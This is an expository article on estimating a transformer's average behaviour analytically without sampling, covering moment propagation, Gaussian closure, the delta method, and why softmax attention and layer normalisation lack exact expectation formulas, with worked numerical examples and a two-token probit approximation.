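# Estimating expectations through softmax attention and layer normalisation without sampling

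## What does it mean to estimate a network's average behaviour without running it?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of layers. Many questions about a network concern its average behaviour over a range of cases, such as its average error on photographs from a certain camera, or the share of requests to which a language model gives a harmful reply. (This share is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.) The usual way to find such an average is to run the network on many random cases and average the results.

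The alternative is to calculate the mean and spread of the numbers after the first layer, then after the second, and so on to the output, without running the network on any input. This requires the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and a description of the inputs. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas of this kind in 1999, and the calculation works well for linear layers and simple activation functions. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain softmax attention and layer normalisation. Both divide by a quantity that depends on the input, so the simple formulas do not cover them.

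### Sampling and its error

The expectation of a random quantity $X$, written $E[X]$, is its average over a stated source of randomness. The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[(X - E[X])^2]$, measures the spread around that average, and the standard deviation is its square root. The covariance of two quantities, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E[(X - E[X])(Y - E[Y])]$, is positive when they tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are independent. For a layer of numbers, the mean vector $m$ contains the averages, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the covariance of each pair, with the variances along its diagonal.

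Monte Carlo sampling estimates an expectation by drawing $N$ independent inputs, running the network on each and averaging the outputs. If a single output has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. This rate does not depend on the network's internal structure or number of inputs, which makes sampling hard to beat. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) express sampling's error as a mean squared error, which is exactly $1/N$ in units of the variance of one output. Their paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, beats sampling for wide networks with random weights.

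Sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. For an event of small probability $p$, the error relative to $p$ after $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% takes a hundred million runs. This is the main reason people in AI safety care about estimating without sampling. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, starts from a "catastrophe detector" that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The detector's expectation is the probability of catastrophe, and ARC's wider plan is to estimate it and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold at once, each with probability $10^{-6}$, and suppose we can tell from the network's structure that the three are independent.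 Then the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Finding that by plain sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs, against some three million to estimate the conditions one by one. ARC admits that the example is simplistic, since real networks will not split so neatly into independent conditions. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from observed outputs.

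### Means and variances through a layer

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$. If $x$ has mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the output $y = Wx + b$ has

$$E[y] = Wm + b, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y) = W \Sigma W^{\top}.$$

Both rules are exact, whatever the distribution of $x$. The step after a linear layer is usually an activation function, which acts on each number separately. The commonest textbook choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. For a Gaussian input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average also has an exact formula, which Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give together with those for other activation functions:

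$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point.

For example, suppose a neuron has two Gaussian inputs, both with mean 1, with variances 2 and 1 and covariance 0.5. Its weights are 1 and −2, and its bias is 2. The mean before the ReLU is $1 - 2 + 2 = 1$. The variance is $1^2 \cdot 2 + (-2)^2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 \cdot (-2) \cdot 0.5 = 4$, so $\sigma = 2$. The formula gives $1 \times 0.691 + 2 \times 0.352 = 1.396$ for the average after the ReLU.

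The estimate that takes the least compute is the mean network, which sets every random quantity to its mean and runs the network once. This gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$, which is 28% too low, because the ReLU cuts off low values and keeps high ones, so spread in the input raises the average. Sampling converges to the right answer, but slowly. The output has a standard deviation of about 1.49, so reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 22,000 draws.

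Moment propagation repeats these two steps to the end of the network. It needs the averages of the neurons and also the covariances between them, which are harder to compute. Wright and colleagues derive the covariances as an infinite series in the correlation between two neurons, valid for any activation function that acts on each number separately. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives closed formulas for the ReLU and several other activation functions.

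### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula for the ReLU assumes a Gaussian input, but the ReLU's output is not Gaussian. In the example, the neuron outputs exactly zero 31% of the time. Applying the formula at the next layer requires a Gaussian input again. The standard approach is Gaussian closure, which treats each layer's activations as Gaussian with the calculated mean and covariance, whatever their true distribution.

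We can reasonably expect a Gaussian approximation to work because each neuron adds up many numbers from the layer before, and sums of many weakly related numbers tend towards a Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in networks with independent random weights, third-order measures of departure from a Gaussian shrink like one over the square root of the layer's width, and fourth-order measures shrink like one over the width. Training destroys that independence, so the argument is weaker for trained networks. In the paper's networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, means and covariances still captured most of what the inner layers did, although the first layer also used finer detail in the images.

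A two-step network from Kuang and Lin shows how closure can fail. The first step gives 2 if a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. The second gives some number $\alpha$ if the result exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Since 2 never exceeds 3, the output is always zero. But closure treats the middle quantity, which has mean 1 and variance 1, as a Gaussian with those moments. Such a Gaussian exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so closure estimates the average output as $0.023\,\alpha$, and the error can be made arbitrarily large by increasing $\alpha$. This is a problem for estimating rare failures, because closure assigns a probability of about 2.3% to an impossible event. Some error of this sort is unavoidable in a fast general method because, as Kuang and Lin point out, calculating a network's output distribution exactly is NP-hard, and nobody has an efficient general algorithm for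 any NP-hard problem.

Closure is one case of a broader kind of reasoning that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we don't know how $X$ and $Y$ are related, we guess that $E[XY]$ is $E[X]\,E[Y]$, and revise the guess if we find a connection. Their main example comes from number theory. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so the chance that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime should be about $1/\ln^2 N$. Known connections between the two events raise this estimate by about 30%. For $x$ and $x+1$, the same guess is far too high, because one of the two is always even.

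In a network, the crudest use of the presumption is to propagate means alone and to multiply them wherever the network multiplies two quantities. Christiano and colleagues note that this puts the average of $z^2$ at 0 for a standard Gaussian $z$, when the truth is 1. Adding covariances repairs it, since $E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ holds exactly. The next gap is then the product of three quantities, for which one needs the third-order cumulant:

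$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] - E[X]E[Y]E[Z] - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)E[Z] - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)E[Y] - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)E[X].$$

The third cumulant of three variables is the part of their average product that their means and covariances do not account for. Cumulants exist at every order. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and for a Gaussian all cumulants from the third order up are zero. Christiano and colleagues introduce cumulant propagation, which carries cumulants through the network up to a chosen order and sets the rest to zero. Stopping at the second order amounts to Gaussian closure. Higher orders take more computation and usually give better estimates.

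Filling in zero for covariances that haven't been calculated usually works, but it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which is impossible. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 between $X$ and $Y$ and between $Y$ and $Z$. If we fill in zero for the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, the estimated average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ is −1.2. Filling in 0.81, the value that adds the least extra structure, gives 0.42. Calculating every covariance removes the problem at this order, but Christiano and colleagues show that it returns at higher orders, and they do not believe that zero is the right default. Layer normalisation divides by the square root of an average of squares, so a negative estimate there would leave no real number to divide by.

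Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, estimate that storing the covariances for a typical transformer would multiply the memory needed for activations by 1,000 to 100,000, so they keep only the variances. The resulting error can be small or very large. In the neuron above, ignoring the covariance of 0.5 raises the variance from 4 to 6 and the average after the ReLU from 1.396 to 1.558, an error of 12%. Kuang and Lin give a more extreme case, in which one Gaussian input of variance 1 is copied into $m$ neurons, which are then averaged. The average equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a calculation without covariances gives $1/m$.

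### The delta method

Where no exact formula exists, the usual tool is a Taylor expansion. To estimate the average of $g(X)$ for a smooth function $g$, the delta method replaces $g$ by a simpler function that matches it at the mean $\mu$. To first order that function is a straight line:

$$E[g(X)] \approx g(\mu), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(g(X)) \approx g'(\mu)^2 \sigma^2.$$

To second order it is a parabola, and the mean picks up a correction for curvature:

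$$E[g(X)] \approx g(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g''(\mu)\, \sigma^2.$$

If $X$ is a vector, the correction becomes half the sum, over all pairs of coordinates, of the second derivative times the covariance.

The exponential function is a useful test because softmax is built from exponentials and the exact answer is simple. For a Gaussian with mean 0, the average of $e^X$ is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 1$ the exact average is 1.65, the first-order estimate is 1 and the second-order estimate is 1.5. With $\sigma = 2$ the exact average is 7.39, but the second-order estimate is only 3. Because the method uses only derivatives at the mean, it works when the spread is small compared with the distance over which $g$ bends, and it can fail badly otherwise. It also fails for the ReLU at $\mu = 1$, where the second derivative is zero, so both orders give 1 although the exact average was 1.396. All the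 ReLU's curvature is in the kink at zero, which doesn't affect the derivatives at $\mu = 1$.

To first order, the average output is the value at the mean input. Wieczorek and colleagues stress that chaining first-order steps through a whole network therefore reproduces the activations of the mean network, and only the variances add new information. Kuang and Lin compare this linear method with exact moment matching under Gaussian closure, for smooth activation functions and small input noise. Halving the standard deviation of the input cuts the linear method's error by a factor of four, because the method omits the second-order correction to the mean, and cuts the error of exact moment matching by a factor of sixteen.

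Division deserves a formula of its own. For a ratio of two random quantities $A$ and $B$ with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the second-order estimate is

$$E\!\left[\frac{A}{B}\right] \approx \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_B} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mu_B^2} + \frac{\mu_A \mathrm{Var}(B)}{\mu_B^3}.$$

The average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, even when the numerator is constant. If $B$ is 1 or 3 with equal chance, the average of $1/B$ is 0.667, but one over the average of $B$ is 0.5. The second-order estimate, 0.625, removes three quarters of the error. When the numerator $A$ and the denominator $B$ vary together, as they nearly always do in a transformer, the covariance term matters as well.

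### Attention and normalisation

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. Attention lets one token's vector draw on those of the others. From the vectors the network computes a query $q$ for the token at hand, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token $j$. The logit for token $j$ is the scaled product $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys. Softmax turns the logits into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

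$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

The sum in the fraction is the softmax denominator, and its logarithm is the log-sum-exp. The denominator depends on every logit, so raising one logit lowers every other token's weight. The theorem of Wright and colleagues therefore does not cover softmax, because it applies only to functions that act on each number separately. The numerator is also one of the terms in the denominator, so the two cannot be treated as independent. Wieczorek and colleagues observe that the logits are quadratic in the input, because queries and keys both come from it, so Gaussian activations do not in general produce Gaussian logits.

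Normalisation layers keep the size of the activations in check. LayerNorm takes a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_j x_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{D}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s} + \beta_i.$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and variance here run across the numbers inside one vector. They are not expectations over random inputs, and they change from input to input. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

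$$r = \sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{D}\sum_j x_j^2}, \qquad y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{r}.$$

In both cases, the divisor is the normaliser scale. An example with two-coordinate vectors shows how it affects averages. Suppose LayerNorm, without $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$, receives (1, 3) half the time and (30, 10) the other half. The outputs are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the average output is (0, 0). But the average input is (15.5, 6.5), which LayerNorm maps to (1, −1). The larger vector dominates the average input, but the two vectors count equally in the average output because LayerNorm divides each by its own scale before the average is taken.

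### Three different averages

An expectation always runs over some stated source of randomness, and the literature on these approximations uses three.

In mechanistic estimation the weights stay fixed and the inputs vary. Wu and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues work this way, as do researchers studying rare failures and engineers who want to know how a finished network will respond to noisy measurements.

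In Bayesian deep learning, the input is instead a particular image or question, and the weights are uncertain. Training gives each weight a mean and a variance, and a prediction should average over the weights that are plausible given the data. Such a network can identify when it should abstain. Sampling many sets of weights for every input takes a lot of computation, while using only the mean weights ignores the variances. The method of Wieczorek and colleagues takes a single pass, with two to three times the computation of an ordinary one. Even the linear layer needs a new rule here, because random weights add variance even when the input has none.

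Signal propagation, the third field, also fixes the input and averages over weights, but these are the random weights a network has before training. Researchers in this field study how signals grow, shrink or become more alike as they pass through many layers. Wu and colleagues use two terms from statistical physics to distinguish this from their own problem. They call an average over inputs for one given network "quenched" and an average over the random choice of network "annealed".

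One tiny network, $f(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, shows how much the choice matters.

| What varies | What stays fixed | True average of $f$ | Mean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x$, Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | $v = w = 1$ | 0.399 | 0 |
| Weights $v$ and $w$, independent Gaussians with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 | $x = 1$ | 1.000 | 1 |
| Weights $v$ and $w$, independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | $x = 1$ | 0 | 0 |

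The mean network is almost exact when the weights are only slightly uncertain, because the ReLU's input almost never gets near the kink. With random inputs, it misses the whole answer. At initialisation it is right only because positive and negative values of $v$ cancel, and the result carries no information about any one network. So good performance by an approximation to attention or LayerNorm under the small weight noise of a trained Bayesian network is weak evidence that it will work over varied inputs, where logits and normaliser scales can move much further. Theorems about random weights need similar care. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee about averages over inputs, but the error it guarantees is an average over random networks, and a trained network is not a typical draw from those.

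## Why is there no exact formula for the average of a softmax over correlated logits?

Suppose moment propagation has reached an attention layer, and the activations entering it are exactly Gaussian with a known mean and covariance. A linear layer would be easy to handle at this point, but nobody has an exact formula for the average attention weight, and the difficulties begin before the softmax.

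### Logits are products

Because a logit multiplies a query by a key, it is not Gaussian even when both of them are. Its mean still has an exact formula. If the query and key are jointly Gaussian with means $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$, then

$$E[s] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\mu_q \cdot \mu_k + \sum_c \mathrm{Cov}(q_c, k_c)\Big),$$

where $c$ runs over their coordinates. The variance has an exact formula too. The mean network keeps only the first term, so it gets the average logit wrong whenever queries and keys vary together.

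The main error in treating logits as Gaussian is in the shape of their distribution. Let $q$ and $k$ be independent standard Gaussians with one coordinate each. Their product has variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but its fourth power averages 9 instead of 3, so extreme values are much more common. The average of $e^{qk}$ is infinite, against 1.65 for a Gaussian logit of the same variance. With more independent coordinates, the logit gets closer to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. With 64 coordinates and a logit variance of 1, the average exponential is 1.655, against 1.649 for a Gaussian. With a variance of 4, the figures are 7.89 and 7.39. The Gaussian approximation is therefore fair for a wide attention head whose coordinates vary independently, but worse for a head in which a few directions dominate the product.

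The Gaussian assumption for the logits is better justified in two situations. One is when the keys stay fixed and only the query varies, because the logits are then linear in the query. The other is a very wide network with random weights. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-width limit of a single attention layer*, prove that the logits there tend to a Gaussian with the usual scaling and a finite number of heads. The layer's output is Gaussian for given logits, but its variance depends on them, so its overall distribution is not Gaussian and has heavier tails. Earlier proofs of a Gaussian output needed infinitely many heads, or a scaling that shrinks every logit to zero, in which case attention no longer measures similarity. Gaussian closure after an attention layer is therefore only an approximation, even in this favourable case.

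Let us grant Gaussian logits anyway, since the remaining obstacles do not depend on this one.

### Adding up exponentials

The exponential of a Gaussian has a lognormal distribution. Its average is exact, and the derivation takes two lines of completing the square, as Berglund (2026), in *Topics in Gaussian Wiener chaos expansion*, shows. For two logits with means $\mu_i, \mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_i^2, \sigma_j^2$,

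$$E[e^{s_i}] = e^{\mu_i + \sigma_i^2/2}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(e^{s_i}, e^{s_j}) = E[e^{s_i}]\,E[e^{s_j}]\,\big(e^{\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j)} - 1\big).$$

These give the exact mean and variance of the softmax denominator $Z$, whatever the correlations. But softmax divides by $Z$, and the mean and variance of $Z$ do not determine the average of $1/Z$. That average depends on the whole distribution of $Z$, in particular on how often $Z$ is small.

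Rook and Kerman (2015) note in *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* that the distribution of such a sum has no closed form. These sums also arise in wireless communications, reliability theory and finance, and some of the approximations are more than 80 years old. Most either derive an approximate distribution or treat the sum as a single lognormal. Ben Hcine and Bouallegue (2015) object in *Highly Accurate Log Skew Normal Approximation to the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* that the accuracy of each earlier method depends heavily on the means and variances and on the part of the distribution being considered. Their own method fits a skewed variant of the lognormal, and in their simulations it is accurate to within 0.01 decibels, or about 0.2%.

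Even an exact formula for the distribution of the denominator would not be enough to give the average attention weight, because the numerator is also one of the terms summed in the denominator.

### The average of a ratio

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, split softmax into two steps: exponentiate each logit, then divide by the total. The averages after the first step are the exact lognormal ones. For the second step the obvious shortcut is to divide the averages:

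$$E[a_i] \approx \frac{e^{\mu_i + \sigma_i^2/2}}{\sum_k e^{\mu_k + \sigma_k^2/2}}.$$

Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator is exact if the denominator is constant, and nearly exact under some other conditions. Otherwise this shortcut can be badly wrong. Suppose one token has a logit fixed at 0 and a second has a Gaussian logit with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. By symmetry, each token gets half the attention on average, but the shortcut gives the second token $e^{4.5}/(1 + e^{4.5}) = 0.989$. Rare, very large logits dominate the average of the exponential, but they also increase the denominator, so the weight never exceeds 1.

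The shortcut also omits covariances, so it gives the same answer whether the logits move together or in opposite directions. Mucsányi and colleagues avoid softmax by building classifiers that apply a function with a tractable Gaussian average to each logit, then divide each result by the total. This is an option when designing a classifier, but it can't give the average behaviour of an existing transformer that uses softmax.

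### Only differences between logits count

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{s_i}$ removes the numerator:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Shekhovtosv, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, write the expected softmax in this way for any number of classes. The logits now appear only through their differences. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so any variation that all logits share drops out. For Gaussian logits, the average weights depend only on the means and covariances of the differences, and in particular on

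$$\mathrm{Var}(s_i - s_j) = \mathrm{Var}(s_i) + \mathrm{Var}(s_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j).$$

A large variance in every logit may therefore have little effect on the attention weights, because the differences between highly correlated logits barely change.

High correlations between logits arise easily in attention because the same query multiplies every key. If the keys are fixed and the coordinates of the query vary independently with equal variance, the correlation between two logits is exactly the cosine of the angle between their keys, so tokens with similar keys have logits that rise and fall together. Shekhovtsov and colleagues ignore dependencies between neurons when they propagate moments. They argue that random vectors are nearly orthogonal, which makes independence plausible at least at initialisation. The same argument would apply to random keys, but training need not keep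 keys orthogonal, and a direction shared by all the keys raises every correlation.

The numerator is gone, but a sum of lognormals remains. Its terms are correlated even if the logits are independent, because every difference contains $s_i$. If the independent logits also have equal variances, the correlation between any two differences is one half. For $n$ tokens, the average weight is an integral over $n - 1$ differences. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, call the general integral "not analytically tractable". Numerical integration on a grid is also impractical. With 20 grid points per difference, ten tokens need about 500 billion evaluations, and a transformer's context can hold many thousands of tokens.

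Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, shows that each softmax weight is an exact function of the weights its token would get in a two-way softmax with each other token. But that function takes the reciprocal of a sum of reciprocals, so the averages of these two-way weights do not determine the average of the full softmax weight unless there are only two tokens.

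### The two-token case

With two tokens, everything depends on the single difference $D = s_1 - s_2$:

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}.$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $D = 0$. If $D$ is Gaussian, the average of $a_1$ is the logistic-normal integral. It has no closed form in general, but *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution* (Pirjol, 2026) gives exact values when the mean of $D$ is an integer multiple of its variance.

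The trick behind these values is short. Fix the variance at $t$, and let $F(m)$ be the average weight on the second token, $1/(1 + e^{D})$, when $D$ has mean $m$. By symmetry, $F(0) = \tfrac12$. Raising the mean of a Gaussian from 0 to $t$ multiplies its density at each point $y$ by $e^{y - t/2}$. So $F(t)$ equals $e^{-t/2}$ times the average of $e^D/(1 + e^D)$ at mean 0. That fraction is one minus the original one, hence

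$$F(t) = e^{-t/2}\,\big(1 - F(0)\big) = \tfrac12 e^{-t/2},$$

and the average weight on the first token is $1 - \tfrac12 e^{-t/2}$. Repeating the step gives the values at means $2t$, $3t$ and so on. Between these points there is nothing comparable, and one has to integrate numerically or use a series. Neither is hard in one dimension. Pirjol's series reaches about sixteen decimal places with ten terms over a wide range of variances, though it converges more slowly for variances below about 0.5. For two tokens, then, the missing formula is an inconvenience. What makes it a serious obstacle is the number of tokens, and the number of separate softmaxes in a transformer, which has one for each token in every head of every layer.

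### What ignoring correlation costs

The table below uses two Gaussian logits, each with variance 4, where the first token's mean is 2 higher than the second's. If their correlation is $r$, their difference has mean 2 and variance $4 + 4 - 8r = 8(1 - r)$. The exact formula gives the rows for $r = 0.875$, where the mean is twice the variance, and $r = 0.75$, where the two are equal. At $r = 1$ the difference is constant. Numerical integration gives the remaining rows.

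| Correlation $r$ | Variance of the difference | Average weight on first token | Average weight on second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.726 | 0.274 |
| −1 | 16 | 0.676 | 0.324 |

Only the correlation between the logits differs across the rows; their individual means and variances stay the same. This changes the average weight on the first token by a fifth of the total attention. The average weight falls as the difference between the logits varies more, because the logistic curve flattens near 1. An increase in the difference can raise the weight from 0.881 by at most 0.119, but a decrease can lower it almost to 0. At $r = 0$, the second token has the higher logit 24% of the time.

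A calculation that tracks only variances has to assume $r = 0$, so it returns 0.726 in every case. If the true correlation is 0.5, the first token's weight comes out 6% too low and the second token's 22% too high. If the true correlation is 1, the second token gets 2.3 times its correct weight. The mean network returns 0.881 in every case, which is right at $r = 1$ and too high everywhere else. Above a correlation of roughly 0.7, the mean network is more accurate, so in this example including variances without covariances gives a worse estimate than leaving out both. Whether that happens in a real attention head depends on how similar its keys are.

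### Multiplying weights by values

Attention outputs $\sum_i a_i v_i$, so any covariance between weights and values counts as well. In a trained transformer there is little reason to expect it to be zero. The key and the value of token $i$ both come from the same activation vector $x_i$, through matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, so for a fixed query

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_i, s_i) = \frac{W_V\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i)\,W_K^{\top} q}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

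This is zero only if the value and the logit pick up uncorrelated parts of the activations.

For jointly Gaussian logits and values, Stein's lemma accounts for the dependence exactly. It starts from a property of the bell curve. If $g$ is Gaussian with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$, then $x\,p(x) = -\sigma^2 p'(x)$. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from $p$ onto any smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast:

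$$E[g\,f(g)] = \int x\,f(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \sigma^2 \int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \sigma^2 E[f'(g)].$$

With several jointly Gaussian variables, the same argument gives a sum of derivatives, each multiplied by a covariance. Let $v$ be one coordinate of a value vector, and apply the rule to $g = v - E[v]$ and to the attention weight $a_i$ as a function of the logits:

$$E[a_i v] = E[a_i]\,E[v] + \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(v, s_j)\, E\!\left[\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j}\right].$$

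The derivatives of softmax are simple. Raising a token's own logit increases its weight at the rate $a_i(1 - a_i)$, and raising another token's logit reduces it at the rate $a_i a_j$. Substituting these gives

$$E[a_i v] = E[a_i]\,E[v] + \mathrm{Cov}(v, s_i)\,E[a_i] - \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(v, s_j)\,E[a_i a_j].$$

Physicists have long used this identity to study disordered magnets, whose states have probabilities given by a softmax. *Introduction to the SK model* (Panchenko, 2014) proves it for values with mean zero, and the derivation above is essentially the same.

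With two tokens, the correction for the first token is $\big(\mathrm{Cov}(v, s_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(v, s_2)\big)\,E[a_1 a_2]$. In the example above at $r = 0.5$, $E[a_1 a_2]$ is 0.112. Suppose $v$ has mean 1, variance 1, and covariance 1 with $s_1$ and 0 with $s_2$. The true average of $a_1 v$ is then $0.775 + 0.112 = 0.888$ (the unrounded terms add up to slightly more than the rounded ones). Assuming independence drops the second term and gives 0.775, which is 13% too low. If the covariance with $s_1$ were −1, the true average would be 0.663, and assuming independence would give a value 17% too high. If $v$ had mean 0, the correction would be the entire average, and assuming independence would give 0.

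The loss depends on how attention spreads. Suppose each token's value has covariance $c$ with its own logit and none with the others. Summing the corrections over all tokens gives

$$c\,\Big(1 - E\Big[\sum_i a_i^2\Big]\Big).$$

When one token gets all the attention, the sum of squares is 1 and the correction disappears, because small changes in the logits no longer affect the weights. When attention spreads evenly over $n$ tokens, the correction is $c\,(1 - 1/n)$, close to the full covariance. Assuming independence is therefore safest for heads that always attend to a single token and riskiest for heads that average over many.

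The method of Wieczorek and colleagues makes a stronger simplification than independence. Following earlier work, it passes only the means through the query and key projections and treats the resulting attention weights as constants, so only the values remain random. In the two-token example with covariance 1, this gives 0.881 for the average of $a_1 v$, close to the true 0.888. The match is a coincidence, because the constant weight is too high by about enough to make up for the omitted covariance between $a_1$ and $v$. With covariance −1, the method still gives 0.881, but the true average is 0.663.

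Freezing the attention weights also removes a source of variance. Suppose the two values are fixed at 1 and −1 and only the logits vary, again with $r = 0.5$. The output then has mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.50, but with frozen weights it has mean 0.76 and no variance. The logits in this example vary a lot, and freezing the weights causes much less error when they vary only slightly, as they may in a trained Bayesian network.

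In the random-weight limit that Sakai and colleagues study, the logits become independent of the values, so the correction vanishes and multiplying the averages is correct. This independence comes from drawing the query, key and value matrices separately at random, and it may not hold after training.

Stein's lemma has limits of its own here. If queries and keys both vary, the logits are not Gaussian and the identity is only approximate, although the covariances that it needs still have an exact formula for Gaussian activations:

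$$\mathrm{Cov}(v, s_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_c \big(\mu_{q,c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(k_{j,c}, v) + \mu_{k_j,c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_c, v)\big).$$

The lemma also doesn't remove the original difficulty, because it replaces the average of weight times value with averages of softmax weights and of their products, $E[a_i]$ and $E[a_i a_j]$, and neither has a closed form. With two tokens, though, $E[a_1 a_2]$ is the derivative of $E[a_1]$ with respect to the mean difference between the logits. A good approximation to the average of the logistic curve therefore gives both, provided its slope is also accurate.

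## How accurate are delta and probit formulas for the average attention weight?

With two tokens, the average attention weight depends only on the mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ of the difference between their logits. It can be estimated with the delta method or with the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic curve with a Gaussian cumulative curve whose average has a closed form. At $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 4$, the probit formula is off by 0.002 and the second-order delta method by 0.054. Both methods extend to many tokens but become less accurate, and the published tests were mostly on classifiers with at most 1,000 classes.

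### Deriving the probit formula

In this section, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the logistic function and $v_i$ is the variance of logit $i$. We want the average of $\sigma(D)$ for a Gaussian $D$, and the derivation takes three steps.

The first step is to find a Gaussian cumulative curve $\Phi(\lambda x)$ that resembles $\sigma(x)$. Both curves rise from 0 to 1 and equal $1/2$ at $x = 0$. Their slopes there are $1/4$ for the logistic curve and $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for the Gaussian one, so they match when $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8} \approx 0.627$. With this $\lambda$, the curves differ by at most 0.018.

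The second step is exact. $\Phi(\lambda x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian $Z$ falls below $\lambda x$. Averaging over $D$ therefore gives the probability that $Z - \lambda D$ is negative, where $Z$ is independent of $D$. This quantity is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1 + \lambda^2 s^2$, so

$$E[\Phi(\lambda D)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 s^2}}\right).$$

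The third step uses the match between the curves again, in the other direction:

$$E[\sigma(D)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

The formula divides the mean difference by a factor that grows with the variance, then applies the logistic curve. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the third step is optional because computers can evaluate $\Phi$ directly, but that it makes the result more accurate. At $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 4$, stopping after the second step gives 0.7828, the full formula gives 0.7768, and the exact average is 0.7752.

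Daunizeau derives a formula of the same form in a different way. The logistic function is the cumulative distribution function of the logistic distribution, which has variance $\pi^2/3$. So $\sigma(x)$ is the probability that $x$ plus logistic noise is positive. If $x$ is Gaussian, the sum has mean $m$ and variance $s^2 + \pi^2/3$. Treating this sum as logistic gives the formula above with the constant $3/\pi^2 \approx 0.304$ in place of $\pi/8 \approx 0.393$. Daunizeau found that a constant of 0.368 fitted simulated averages best.

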